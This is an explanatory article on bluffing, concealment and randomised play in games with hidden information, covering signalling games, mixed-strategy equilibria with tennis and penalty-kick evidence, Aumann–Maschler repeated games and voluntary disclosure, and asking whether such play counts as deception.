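# Bluffing, concealment and randomised play in games with hidden information, and whether they are deception

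## Hidden information, signals and beliefs in games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. A game has hidden information when a player must move without knowing a fact that affects the result, such as the cards in an opponent's hand or the beach where an army plans to land. Players of such games do things that look like deceit. They bet on worthless hands, keep quiet about what they know, and mass dummy tanks opposite a coast they do not intend to attack. Some also randomise their choices, for example by tossing a coin, so that nobody can predict them.

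Economists, philosophers of biology and philosophers of language disagree about whether any of this is deception, even when they are considering the same bet. The case is hard because the bet need not depend on a gullible opponent. In at least one small card game, which mathematicians have solved completely, the best play includes betting on the worst hand even against an opponent who knows exactly how often the player does so. Describing precisely what such an opponent does and does not know requires some formal concepts, which a hiring decision can illustrate.

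### Information sets and strategies

The example adapts a model by the economist Michael Spence, in which workers use education to signal their ability to employers, who cannot observe it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) treats Spence's model as the canonical case. Suppose that half of all workers are able and half are less able. Chance, which game theorists call "nature", moves first by determining the worker's ability. The worker knows his own ability, but the employer does not. The worker then either takes a diploma or goes without, and the employer, who sees only that choice, offers him a senior or a junior post.

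```
Nature draws the worker's ability
├── able (probability 1/2)
│   ├── diploma ........ employer moves at position 1
│   └── no diploma ..... employer moves at position 2
└── less able (probability 1/2)
    ├── diploma ........ employer moves at position 3
    └── no diploma ..... employer moves at position 4
```

The payoffs in this game are made up. A senior post is worth 4 to any worker and a junior post 0. Earning the diploma lowers an able worker's payoff by 1 and a less able worker's by 2, because less able workers find studying harder. The employer gains 1 from an able worker in a senior post, loses 3 from a less able worker there, and gets 0 from any worker in a junior post.

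The employer faces a worker with a diploma at both position 1 and position 3, and cannot tell which position it is in. These positions form an *information set*, a set of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Positions 2 and 4 form another. John von Neumann introduced the concept to model players who have not seen some earlier move (*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, 2014). In chess, every information set contains a single position because both players see every move, so game theorists call it a game of perfect information.

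A strategy is a complete plan that covers every point where the player might have to move, including points that, as the game-theory entry in the Encyclopedia of Information Systems notes, may never arise in play. It must prescribe the same behaviour at every position in an information set, because the player cannot tell those positions apart. With four positions and two posts, this rule leaves the employer with four plans instead of sixteen. For example, the employer cannot plan to give senior posts to able workers with diplomas and junior posts to less able workers with diplomas, because it does not know which workers are able. The rule also applies to random choices, so the employer may toss a coin whenever it sees a diploma, but the odds must be the same at position 1 as at position 3.

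The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) illustrates the constraint with a puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver gets home (payoff 4) if he leaves the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he passes both he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). He is absent-minded, so at an exit he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. He therefore cannot plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. If he plans to exit he gets 0, and if he plans to continue he gets 1. He does a little better by randomising, since continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit earns him 4/3 on average. Game theorists normally assume *perfect recall*, which means that players, unlike this driver, remember their own moves and can be uncertain only about what nature and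 other players did.

A *pure strategy* specifies one action at each information set, while a *mixed strategy* assigns fixed probabilities to the available actions. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Playing heads is a pure strategy, and playing heads with probability 60% and tails with probability 40% is a mixed one. Matching pennies is also a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The hiring game is not zero-sum, since both sides benefit when an able worker holds a senior post.

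An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain on average by changing only their own strategy. Gains are averaged because chance may affect the outcome. John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have several.

### Signals and what they reveal

The hiring game is a *signalling game*, in which an informed sender acts first and an uninformed receiver responds to what it observes. Lecture notes on the subject, Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Signaling Games*, divide it into four stages:

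1. Nature draws a state, which is the fact that the sender will know and the receiver will not.
2. The sender sees the state and chooses an action.
3. The receiver sees that action, but not the state, and responds.
4. Both players collect their payoffs.

Economists usually call the state the sender's "type". The signal need not be a statement. Sobel's examples include a firm's warranty on its goods and a strong deer's extra-large antlers.

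The receiver begins with a *prior*, its probabilities for the states before it sees anything. After the signal it has a *posterior*. Bayes's rule connects the two:

P(t | s) = P(t) × σ(s | t) ÷ Σ [ P(t′) × σ(s | t′) ]

Here t is a state, s is a signal, P(t) is the prior probability of t, and σ(s | t) is the probability that the sender's strategy produces s when the state is t. The sum runs over all states t′. The numerator is the probability that t and s occur together, and the denominator is the probability that s occurs at all.

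Suppose that half of all workers are able, that every able worker takes the diploma, and that a less able worker takes it with probability 1/3. The posterior probability that a worker with a diploma is able is then (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3), which is 3/4. For example, among 600 workers, all 300 able ones and 100 of the 300 less able ones hold diplomas, so 300 of the 400 diploma holders are able. A worker without a diploma is certainly less able.

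The calculation used the workers' strategy at every step because that strategy determines how strongly a diploma indicates ability. If less able workers never took a diploma, seeing one would raise the employer's probability that a worker is more able from 1/2 to 1, and if they always took one, the probability would stay at 1/2.

The workers' behaviour in this example is part of an equilibrium in which the employer gives a junior post to everyone without a diploma and tosses a fair coin between the two posts for everyone with one. Neither the employer nor any worker can gain by changing strategy alone. Giving a diploma holder a senior post brings the employer 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as a junior post, so it is willing to choose by coin toss. A worker without a diploma is certainly less able, and giving him a senior post would lose the employer 3. A less able worker with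 a diploma gets the senior post half the time, which brings him 2 on average, but the diploma costs him 2. He does equally well without it, so he too is willing to randomise. An able worker pays only 1 for the diploma, so he does better with it.

The check on the employer depended on its belief of 3/4. Equilibrium in games like this one therefore also requires beliefs to follow from the strategies by Bayes's rule wherever the rule applies. Economists call an equilibrium that meets both requirements a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

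This equilibrium is *partly revealing* because the employer learns something about the state from the diploma, but not everything. If a less able worker's cost rises from 2 to 5, even a guaranteed senior post is not worth that cost. There is then a *separating* equilibrium, in which able workers take the diploma, less able workers do not, and the employer can infer each worker's ability from whether they have one. In a *pooling* equilibrium, the sender's action reveals nothing. The game with the original costs also has a pooling equilibrium, in which no worker takes a diploma, everyone gets a junior post, and the employer would give a junior post even to a worker who had a diploma.

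That last response looks odd, and it depends on a gap in Bayes's rule. If nobody ever takes a diploma, the denominator is zero and the rule gives no answer. The employer may then believe anything about an unexpected diploma holder. Even odds are enough to support the response, since a senior post would then lose the employer 1 on average. As Sobel explains, this freedom is why signalling games tend to have so many equilibria, and theorists have worked hard on arguments for discarding the implausible ones.

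A diploma is costly to earn, whereas *cheap talk* consists of messages that are free to send and do not bind the sender. If workers could say "I am able" instead of earning a diploma, every worker would say it to get the senior post, so the employer would learn nothing and should ignore it. More generally, cheap talk can inform a receiver only if senders in different states want different responses from the receiver. When the two sides' interests are close but not identical, the sender can convey partial information. In a well-known model by Crawford and Sobel, the sender reveals only the interval in which the state lies.

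Cheap talk between outright opponents conveys no information. The economist Vincent Crawford explains why in his lecture *Deceived while Rational?* (2019). An informative message would let the receiver choose a better response, and in a zero-sum game the receiver's gain is the sender's loss, so the sender would do better to send an uninformative message. This argument does not apply to a bet at cards, which is not cheap talk because it puts money at risk.

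### Error about the strategy and error about the state

Two employers might interview a less able worker who holds a diploma. The first thinks that less able workers never take diplomas. It applies Bayes's rule correctly and concludes that he is certainly able, because it is mistaken about the workers' strategy. The second knows that a third of less able workers take diplomas, and it calculates a 3/4 probability that he is able. That probability is exactly right for diploma holders in general. The second employer is wrong only about the state in this play of the game, where seeing the diploma has made it lean further towards "able" although the worker is less able.

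Experience can correct the naive employer's error but not the well-informed employer's. After a few hundred hires, the naive employer would notice that a quarter of its diploma holders were less able, when it had expected none. The well-informed employer would learn nothing from this because it already expected a quarter to be less able, and it still cannot tell which ones they are.

In equilibrium, players can be wrong about the state but not about each other's strategies. Each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, and the receiver applies Bayes's rule to the sender's actual strategy. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a belief *rational* when it follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes's rule, and *accurate* when it gives probability 1 to the true state. The belief of 3/4 is rational but inaccurate.

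In equilibrium, a rational receiver can believe that something false is very likely, but can't be certain of it after a signal that the sender's strategy produces in the true state. For example, if less able workers ever get diplomas, an employer who sees a diploma must still assign some probability to the worker being less able.

Equilibrium analysis assumes that players make no mistakes about each other's strategies, but people often do. Crawford writes that equilibrium bundles individual rationality with the "far stronger assumption that players' beliefs are coordinated". His leading example is the fake invasion army that the Allies set up in the Thames Estuary in 1944. He treats it as roughly a cheap-talk message between enemies, which the Germans would have ignored in equilibrium. They believed it, or perhaps second-guessed it one time too many, and overdefended Calais while the Allies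 landed in Normandy. Crawford admits that the history was much more complicated, but in his model the Germans were wrong about how the Allies chose their messages as well as where they would land. He also reviews experiments in which receivers whose interests were partly opposed to the senders' trusted messages more than they would in any equilibrium.

Deceit is easy to recognise when it works through a mistake about strategy, and hardly anyone would deny that the dummy army was deception. It is harder to judge when the receiver is right about the sender's strategy, and three kinds of behaviour in the hiring game raise this problem. The first is randomising, as the employer does when it tosses its coin. The second is *withholding*, which means acting or staying silent so that the receiver does not learn the state. An able worker does this in the pooling equilibrium, where he goes without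 a diploma and looks like everybody else. The third is sending a *false signal*, an action that moves the receiver's belief away from the true state. The less able worker with a diploma does this by raising the probability the employer assigns to "able" from 1/2 to 3/4.

A *bluff* is a false signal of strength, such as a bet with a weak hand, and a *slow-play* is a false signal of weakness, such as declining to bet with a strong one. A *feint* is a visible use of resources against one target to draw the defence away from another. A player can also randomise over whether to send a false signal, as a less able worker does by taking a diploma one time in three.

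Which of these behaviours are deception, and does equilibrium play under hidden information already involve it? In equilibrium, the employer knows the workers' strategy but still forms a false belief about the individual worker.

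## Randomising to stay unpredictable

Matching pennies isolates the employer's coin toss from the rest of the hiring game. Nature makes no move, so neither player starts out knowing something the other doesn't. Suppose Ann and Bob play for a penny a round. Each keeps a coin covered until both have chosen heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match.

### Solving matching pennies

Ann's winnings, in pennies, are:

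| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Ann shows tails | −1 | +1 |

In matching pennies, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because whichever sides the two players show, the one who lost a penny would have won one by showing the other side.

Suppose instead that Ann shows heads with probability p. Bob's average winnings are then:

- from heads, (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
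- from tails, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If Ann shows heads 60% of the time, Bob can show tails every time and win a fifth of a penny per round on average. She can prevent this kind of exploitation only by showing heads half the time (p = 1/2), which makes Bob's expected payoff 0 whether he shows heads or tails. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives Bob the same half-and-half mix.

Bob's payoffs determine Ann's mix. When both play half and half, Ann does equally well with either side, so her own winnings give her no reason to mix rather than simply show heads. If Bob had to pay three pennies when both coins show heads, Ann would show heads only a third of the time in equilibrium, even though heads could now win her more, because that is the mix that would leave Bob indifferent between heads and tails.

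Nobody in this game observes a signal. Bob chooses his side without seeing anything Ann has done, and he correctly assigns heads a probability of 1/2. There is no hidden state for him to be wrong about, and nothing moves his belief away from the truth, so he is uncertain but not misled. If they play a hundred rounds, he sees all of Ann's earlier coins, but he can't use them to predict the next one because the tosses are independent.

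### The announcement test

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies has a *value*, a result called the minimax theorem. One player has a mix that wins her at least that amount on average, whatever her opponent does, and the opponent has a mix that keeps her average from going any higher. The value of ordinary matching pennies is 0, and the version with the three-penny payment is worth a third of a penny per round to Ann.

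A tennis serve shows what the theorem implies. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, treat each point as a small zero-sum game. The server aims at the receiver's left or right, while the receiver guesses a side and leans towards it. Their illustrative numbers give the server's chance of winning the point:

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
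| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the receiver leans left 2 times in 3, and the server serves left 8 times in 15. The server then wins 65% of points.

The server could announce those odds, and the receiver would still lose 65% of points whichever way he leaned. Other announcements would make the server win fewer points. If he had to name a single direction in advance, his best choice would be left, which would win him 58%. If he announced that he would serve left 70% of the time, the receiver would always lean left and hold him to 62.5%. And if he kept to the right odds but gave away each serve before hitting it, he would win only about 54%.

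A strategy passes what can be called the *announcement test* if the player could publish it, exact probabilities included, and lose nothing, so long as the outcome of each draw stays secret. Such a player does not rely on an opponent being mistaken about the strategy. The Allies' dummy army of 1944 fails the test, at least in Crawford's model, because the Germans would have ignored it if they had known how the Allies chose their messages. In card games the player's hand is also secret, and a randomised strategy can produce false signals about it.

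The guarantee holds only in zero-sum games. Suppose the employer in the hiring game announces that it will toss a coin. This leaves the less able workers indifferent between taking a diploma and not, so they might all take one, and the employer would then lose half a unit per worker on average instead of breaking even. Their indifference doesn't protect the employer, because their gain is not its loss.

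### What a mixed strategy may mean

Taken literally, a mixed strategy means that a player deliberately chooses an action by lottery. Few goalkeepers toss a coin before a penalty, though, and the theory gives them little reason to. In equilibrium, every action in the mix has the same expected payoff, so a player could drop the lottery without any immediate loss. In zero-sum games, a partial reason to randomise is that the mix secures the value of the game even against an opponent who guesses the player's strategy, whereas a player who settles on one side depends on the opponent not noticing.

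John Harsanyi, a game theorist, proposed another reading, now known as purification, in which nobody tosses anything. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, starts from the thought that a payoff table is only approximate. Suppose that on each round Ann gets a small private bonus for showing heads, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to a tenth of a penny, and that Bob gets one of his own. Each knows only their own bonus. Ann can't simply follow hers, because it always favours heads and Bob would exploit her. In equilibrium each player has a cutoff and shows heads only when the bonus exceeds it:

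| | Ann shows heads | Bob shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of up to 1/10 penny | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Bonus of up to 1/100 penny | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Both players now follow pure strategies, and their choices approach the half-and-half mix as the bonuses shrink. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* gives the general result that almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of pure equilibria in games with small private disturbances like these.

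On this reading, matching pennies does have a hidden state: Ann's bonus, which she acts on and Bob doesn't know. If he learned it, he could work out her coin and win every round, so staying unpredictable amounts to withholding the bonus from him. The withholding is mild, since the bonus is trivial and matters to Bob only because it decides her coin. The literal reading is similar, because once Ann has tossed her coin and covered it, she also knows something Bob doesn't. Neither reading includes a false signal, because Bob sees nothing before he moves.

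Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger offered a third interpretation in their 1995 paper *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, in which Ann's mix describes Bob's uncertainty about her. Ann may have picked heads for a definite reason or for none, and "half and half" means that Bob thinks heads and tails equally likely. They show that if the players in a two-player game know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's probabilities, then those probabilities form an equilibrium. The equilibrium is then in the players' beliefs, so neither has to randomise or keep a private bonus. Bob's belief still doesn't move away from the truth.

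### Win rates in tennis and soccer

Economists have used professional sport to check whether people play such equilibria. They can see who wins, but not the payoff table or which way a receiver leans. If the receiver leans in the right proportions, the server wins equally often on both sides. Equal win rates for a server are therefore evidence about the receiver's mix, just as Bob's indifference depended on Ann's mix.

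Walker and Wooders collected 3,026 first serves from ten matches between leading men, mostly finals of major tournaments. They divided each match into four games, according to who was serving and from which side of the court. They tested the 40 games for equal win rates at the 5% significance level and found one apparent departure, when chance alone should produce about two. Students did much worse in a laboratory card game that Barry O'Neill ran with 50 players in pairs. Ten of them failed the same test, when chance would account for two or three.

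The tennis sample was too small to be conclusive. In a game like the one above, if the receivers had leaned left half the time instead of two thirds, Walker and Wooders's combined test would have detected the error only 58% of the time. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) used a much larger sample in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, with ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves in 3,172 matches. The results for men were much the same. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, for example, servers won 65.0% of points when they aimed left and 64.7% when they aimed right.

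The corresponding figures for women were 57.9% and 56.6%, but the evidence for equal win rates was less clear. The new test has a random element, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in 45% of runs for women's first serves, but in only one run for men's. The departure from equal win rates occurred when lower-ranked women were receiving, while women in the top half of the sample showed no clear departure. Gauriot and colleagues conjecture that the men's serve is so fast that a man who leans the wrong way too often never reaches the courts with cameras, which fits the difference between higher- and lower-ranked women.

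Penalty kicks resemble matching pennies even more closely. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to commit before seeing where it is going. *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose, 2002) studied all 459 penalties taken in the top French and Italian leagues over three years. Most kickers had taken only a few, so the paper looked for predictions that would still hold when players of different abilities were pooled. One prediction is that kickers shoot down the middle more often than goalkeepers stay there, and Gauriot and colleagues report that the data supported it. The evidence on individuals was weaker. Among the 27 kickers with at least five penalties, five had scoring rates that differed across directions at the 10% significance level, compared with about 2.7 expected by chance.

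Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, had more kicks per player. From 1,417 penalties, mostly in Spain, Italy and England, he picked out 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each faced at least 30. Scoring rates ranged from 58% when both players chose the kicker's weaker side to 95% when the kicker chose it and the goalkeeper went the other way. From such rates he calculated the equilibrium mix and compared it with what players did:

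| Share choosing the kicker's weaker side | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kickers | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Goalkeepers | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Success rates on the two sides differed significantly for only three of the 42 players, about as many as would be expected by chance. Gauriot and colleagues object that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so his penalties aren't repetitions of one game. Palacios-Huerta had anticipated this objection and repeated the test on random subsets of each player's penalties. He got much the same results, which suggests that the change of opponent matters little.

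These results don't show whether players are running a deliberate lottery or responding to Harsanyi's private bonuses, since both predict the same frequencies. Palacios-Huerta thinks players act on instinct built up over years of play, and Walker and Wooders allow that players may know the right mix only subconsciously.

### Whether the choices are independent

A server who strictly alternated left and right would split serves evenly but be completely predictable. Equilibrium therefore requires both the right proportions and *serial independence*, which means that earlier choices carry no information about the next one. In the terms of the announcement test, a pattern reveals part of the draw.

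Walker and Wooders found that the tennis players they studied changed the direction of their serves too often for random play. In a combined test, the probability of such a result was about one in a thousand if each serve's direction were independent of the previous ones. People asked to produce random sequences in psychology experiments also switch too often. A later study by Hsu, Huang and Tang found no such pattern in tennis, and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*, describes the disagreement as a long-standing debate.

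The larger data set supports Walker and Wooders. Gauriot and colleagues found that both men and women switch sides too often. They estimate that a man who serves to each side equally often overall will follow a serve to the right with another only 42% of the time, and a woman only 34%. Higher-ranked men switch less predictably than lower-ranked men, but ranking makes no difference among women.

Palacios-Huerta, by contrast, found that his penalty takers and goalkeepers chose independently. His 42 players had at most 50 kicks each, so a slight tendency to switch would have been hard to detect. Penalties also come days or weeks apart, and a kicker may feel less need to vary his choice than a tennis player who served a minute ago. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 play choices in American football, and found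 excessive switching in both, as in tennis. They also found that pitchers threw too many fastballs and football teams passed too little. By their rough estimate, correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

Some of the switching in tennis may not be an error. If hitting one serve makes the next in the same direction easier or harder, the payoffs change from serve to serve, and the best mix changes with them. If it is an error, it is a fairly small one. The average correlation between one first serve and the next was −0.086 for men. In Walker and Wooders's illustrative game, a receiver who knew of a pattern that strong would have true information about the next serve, and using it fully would cut the server's share of points from 65% to about 64%.

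## Withholding information

A covered coin has to stay secret only briefly, because Ann acts on it once and the round is over. A player who knows something that matters in many rounds faces a harder choice, because she profits from it only by acting on it, and an opponent who sees her actions can work out what she knows.

Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this problem between 1965 and 1968 in research on arms-control negotiations. In its account of Aumann's work, the 2005 Nobel Prize committee described a choice between using information for short-run gains, at the risk of revealing it, and concealing it to gain more later. The best choice depends on the payoffs, and sometimes it is to reveal part of the information.

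### Three repeated games

In Aumann and Maschler's model, two players repeat a zero-sum game for ever. Nature first picks one of two payoff tables, A or B, with equal probability, and only Ann learns which. In each round Ann picks a row while Bob picks a column, and each then sees the other's choice. Bob doesn't see the payoffs as they go along, since a single win for Ann could give the table away. Both players care about their average winnings over the long run. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through three pairs of tables. In the first pair, Ann's winnings in pennies are:

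| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they played only one round, Ann would do best to pick Top with table A and Bottom with table B. Bob would have to guess, and she would win half a penny on average. But once Bob has seen her row, he knows the table. If she picked Top, he plays Right in every later round, and if she picked Bottom, he plays Left, so Ann never wins again.

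Ann could instead ignore what she knows and toss a coin to choose her row in every round. Bob would still think the tables equally likely, and Ann would win an average of a quarter of a penny a round whichever column he picked. Over ten rounds that comes to 2.5 pennies, compared with half a penny if she uses her knowledge from the start. If both players knew that the tenth round was the last, she could toss a coin for nine rounds and use her knowledge in the tenth, for an average total of 2.75 pennies.

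Bob's belief stays at 1/2 because Ann plays as she would if she had never seen the table. She withholds information without sending a false signal. Her strategy also passes the announcement test, since she could tell Bob that she was tossing a coin and he would still lose a quarter of a penny per round.

The second pair is the same except that −1 replaces 1:

| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
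|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Ann can now avoid every loss by picking Bottom with table A and Top with table B. Bob learns the table after one round but can't use that information to win anything. Full disclosure is optimal for Ann because it gets her 0, the highest number in either table. If she ignored her knowledge instead, Bob could win a quarter of a penny per round from her by tossing a coin of his own.

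In the third pair, Bob has three columns:

| | A: Left | A: Middle | A: Right | B: Left | B: Middle | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Ann earns nothing here from either full disclosure or full concealment. If Bob learns the table, he plays Middle when it is A and Left when it is B, and she gets 0 whichever row she picks. If she ignores the table, he plays Right, and her payoff averages 0 in either row.

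Ann does better by revealing some of what she knows. Before the first round she picks a row at random, and she then plays it in every round. She picks Top with probability 3/4 if the table is A and 1/4 if it is B. By Bayes's rule, Bob's probability for table A rises to 3/4 if he sees Top and falls to 1/4 if he sees Bottom. He learns nothing more from later rounds, because she always plays the same row. If he has seen Top, Left would now cost him 3 pennies per round on average, while Middle and Right would each cost him 1. Bottom is the mirror image, so Ann earns an average of 1 penny per round.

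A quarter of the time, the lottery moves Bob's belief in the wrong direction. If the table is A and Ann draws Bottom, he ends up three-quarters sure that it is B. Ann's best play therefore includes false signals, which help her because Bob can't be certain the table is A when he sees Top. A misleading draw needn't earn her more than an accurate one. If Bob answers Top with an even mix of Middle and Right, for example, she averages 1 penny per round whichever table is in use.

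This strategy also passes the announcement test, because Ann could publish the odds of her lottery and still earn 1. Bob would do much worse if he misunderstood the strategy. If he took Top as proof of table A and Bottom as proof of table B, Ann could keep playing the opposite row and win 4 pennies in every round after the first. A Bob who knows her strategy would not make this mistake, but economists disagree about whether her partial disclosure still deceives him.

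### The concavification theorem

Aumann and Maschler proved a theorem that determines how much Ann should reveal in any game of this kind. Let p be Bob's probability for table A, and let u(p) be what Ann can earn per round at that belief if she ignores what she knows. Bob then in effect faces a single table whose entries average those of A and B, with weights p and 1 − p. In the first pair, u(p) = p(1 − p), and in the second, u(p) = −p(1 − p). In the third, u(p) has two peaks:

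| | p = 0 | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 | p = 3/4 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 0 |
| Second pair | 0 | −3/16 | −1/4 | −3/16 | 0 |
| Third pair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The theorem states that the value of the repeated game is cav u(p), the *concavification* of u. This is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. If u is drawn as a curve, its concavification has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top. In symbols:

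cav u(p) = the maximum of Σ λ(s) × u(p(s)), subject to Σ λ(s) × p(s) = p

Here s is a signal that Ann might send, λ(s) is its overall probability, and p(s) is Bob's probability for table A after he sees it. The curve for the first pair is already concave, so Ann can't gain by moving Bob's belief. The curve for the second pair dips between its ends and the string runs straight between them at height 0, so Ann should move Bob's belief all the way to 0 or 1. For the third pair, the string runs between the curve's two peaks at height 1, so she should move his belief to 1/4 or 3/4.

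The proof that Ann can earn this much relies on a result called the splitting lemma. She can produce any set of posteriors that average back to the prior. To do so, she solves Bayes's rule for her own strategy:

σ(s | t) = λ(s) × P(t | s) ÷ P(t)

In the third game, she wants Bob to see Top half the time and, when he does, to believe the table is A with probability 3/4. When the table is A, she must therefore play Top with probability 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4.

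Ann can't earn more than cav u per round in the long run, because Bob's belief can't keep changing. Whatever her strategy is, the average of his possible posteriors equals his prior, and this limits how much his belief can change in total. Eventually his belief nearly settles, so Ann must be playing almost the same way with either table. From then on she can earn little more than u at the belief he has reached. In a game of n rounds she may still do better than cav u, as in the ten-round example, but the excess per round is at most a constant divided by √n.

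This constraint on Bob's beliefs also limits how far a sender can mislead a receiver who knows her strategy. Suppose the third game uses table A. Three times in four Bob ends up giving A a probability of 3/4, and otherwise 1/4, for an average of 5/8. He started at 1/2, so his belief moves towards the truth on average despite the false signals. The same is true of any strategy Ann might use, as long as Bob applies Bayes's rule to it correctly.

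The theorem holds only in part when the players care about some feature of the long run other than their average winnings. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) show that, for a broad class of such payoffs, cav u is still the most that the informed player can guarantee. But the opponent may no longer be able to hold her to that amount, so the game may have no value.

### Silence

Ann has to pick a row in every round, but a person with a secret can often say nothing. Whether silence hides anything depends on what the audience infers from it.

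Jiang (2025), in *Module 4* of a Duke University course, uses the example of a manager selling a firm to explain why she won't be able to hide its value. She wants the highest price she can get. She knows what the firm is worth, while buyers know only that every value between nothing and $1 million is equally likely. She can prove the value or stay silent, but she can't forge a proof.

If every manager stayed silent, buyers would pay the average value, $500,000. A manager whose firm was worth more than that would then prove it. The remaining firms would all be worth less than $500,000, so buyers would pay only $250,000 for one of them. Managers with firms worth between $250,000 and $500,000 would then prove their value too, which would cut the price of the rest to $125,000. This would continue until every manager whose firm was worth anything had disclosed its value.

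Buyers and managers can reach this conclusion by reasoning alone. Suppose that all firms worth less than some amount v stay silent. Buyers then pay v/2 for a silent firm, so a manager whose firm is worth only slightly less than v would do better to disclose. The same is true for any v above 0, so buyers assume that a silent firm is worth nothing, even though disclosure is voluntary. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published this argument, now known as *unravelling*, in 1981.

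Unravelling depends on several assumptions. Jiang lists two: that disclosure is free, and that managers always have information and buyers know they do. The sender must also know what the audience counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses firms that may prefer to say nothing because they are unsure of their audience's preferences.

A cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents a model by Robert Verrecchia in which the manager stays silent unless the increase in price covers the cost. If proof costs $100,000 in the example above, firms worth less than $200,000 stay silent and sell for $100,000. A firm worth exactly $200,000 ends up with $100,000 whether it stays silent or pays for proof. Buyers can't tell the silent firms apart, but they know all of them are worth less than $200,000.

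In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings, as with their own earnings forecasts. His answer, as Smith explains it, is that some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. When a manager stays silent, buyers don't know whether he is hiding bad news or has no news, so managers who are hiding something can pass for uninformed ones.

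Suppose one manager in four has no information about her firm's value. In equilibrium, informed managers disclose if their firms are worth more than $333,000 and otherwise stay silent. Half of the silent managers are uninformed, with firms worth $500,000 on average, and the other half are hiding bad news, with firms worth $167,000 on average. Buyers therefore pay $333,000 for a silent firm, and an informed manager whose firm is worth exactly that does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. More generally, if a share q of managers are uninformed, the cutoff for disclosure is √q ÷ (1 + √q) of the maximum value. Even if only one manager in a hundred is uninformed, informed managers with firms worth up to about $91,000 stay silent.

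Full disclosure returns as q approaches zero. Dye's later paper *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that the cutoff falls as buyers become more likely to find out whether the firm has received information.

Managers who hide bad news gain from it, but their silence doesn't move buyers' beliefs away from the truth. In the example with one uninformed manager in four, silence doubles the probability that buyers assign to any value below $333,000 and halves the probability of any value above it. A manager who hides that her firm is worth $100,000 therefore makes buyers consider that value more likely, although they still pay too much. Her silence withholds information without being a false signal, unlike Ann's lottery in the third game. Some philosophers would still ask whether the manager deceives by omission.

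The buyers don't lose money on average, because the price already allows for concealment. The uninformed managers bear the cost. They receive $333,000 for their firms, but would receive $500,000 if nobody hid bad news. Their average loss of $167,000 equals the concealing managers' average gain.

Smith thinks Dye's model may apply to drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times that investors can't observe. He finds it harder to apply to earnings forecasts, because a firm seems likely to have some useful information about its own earnings. Managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

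### Acting under cover of noise

Dye's managers can conceal information safely because other people are silent for innocent reasons. A player who has to act can similarly hide what she knows if her opponent sees her actions imperfectly. In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, Waizmann (2022) studies an informed player who faces a succession of opponents. The concavification theorem still holds if each opponent can see all the earlier moves, but if they see them imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more than she could against a single long-lived opponent.

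*Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) analyses how fast a player should use up a secret under such cover. In one example, an attacker is building up forces at two possible landing sites, and only he knows which site has the terrain that suits him better. The defender gets a blurred view of the build-up and divides her own forces between the sites. The invasion will begin when the weather allows, which nobody can predict. Forces at the better site are worth more to the attacker if the weather clears today, but sending them there also helps the defender work out which site it is.

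The solution depends on a single number, which Anderson and Smith call the deception parameter:

ψ = r × σ² ÷ M²

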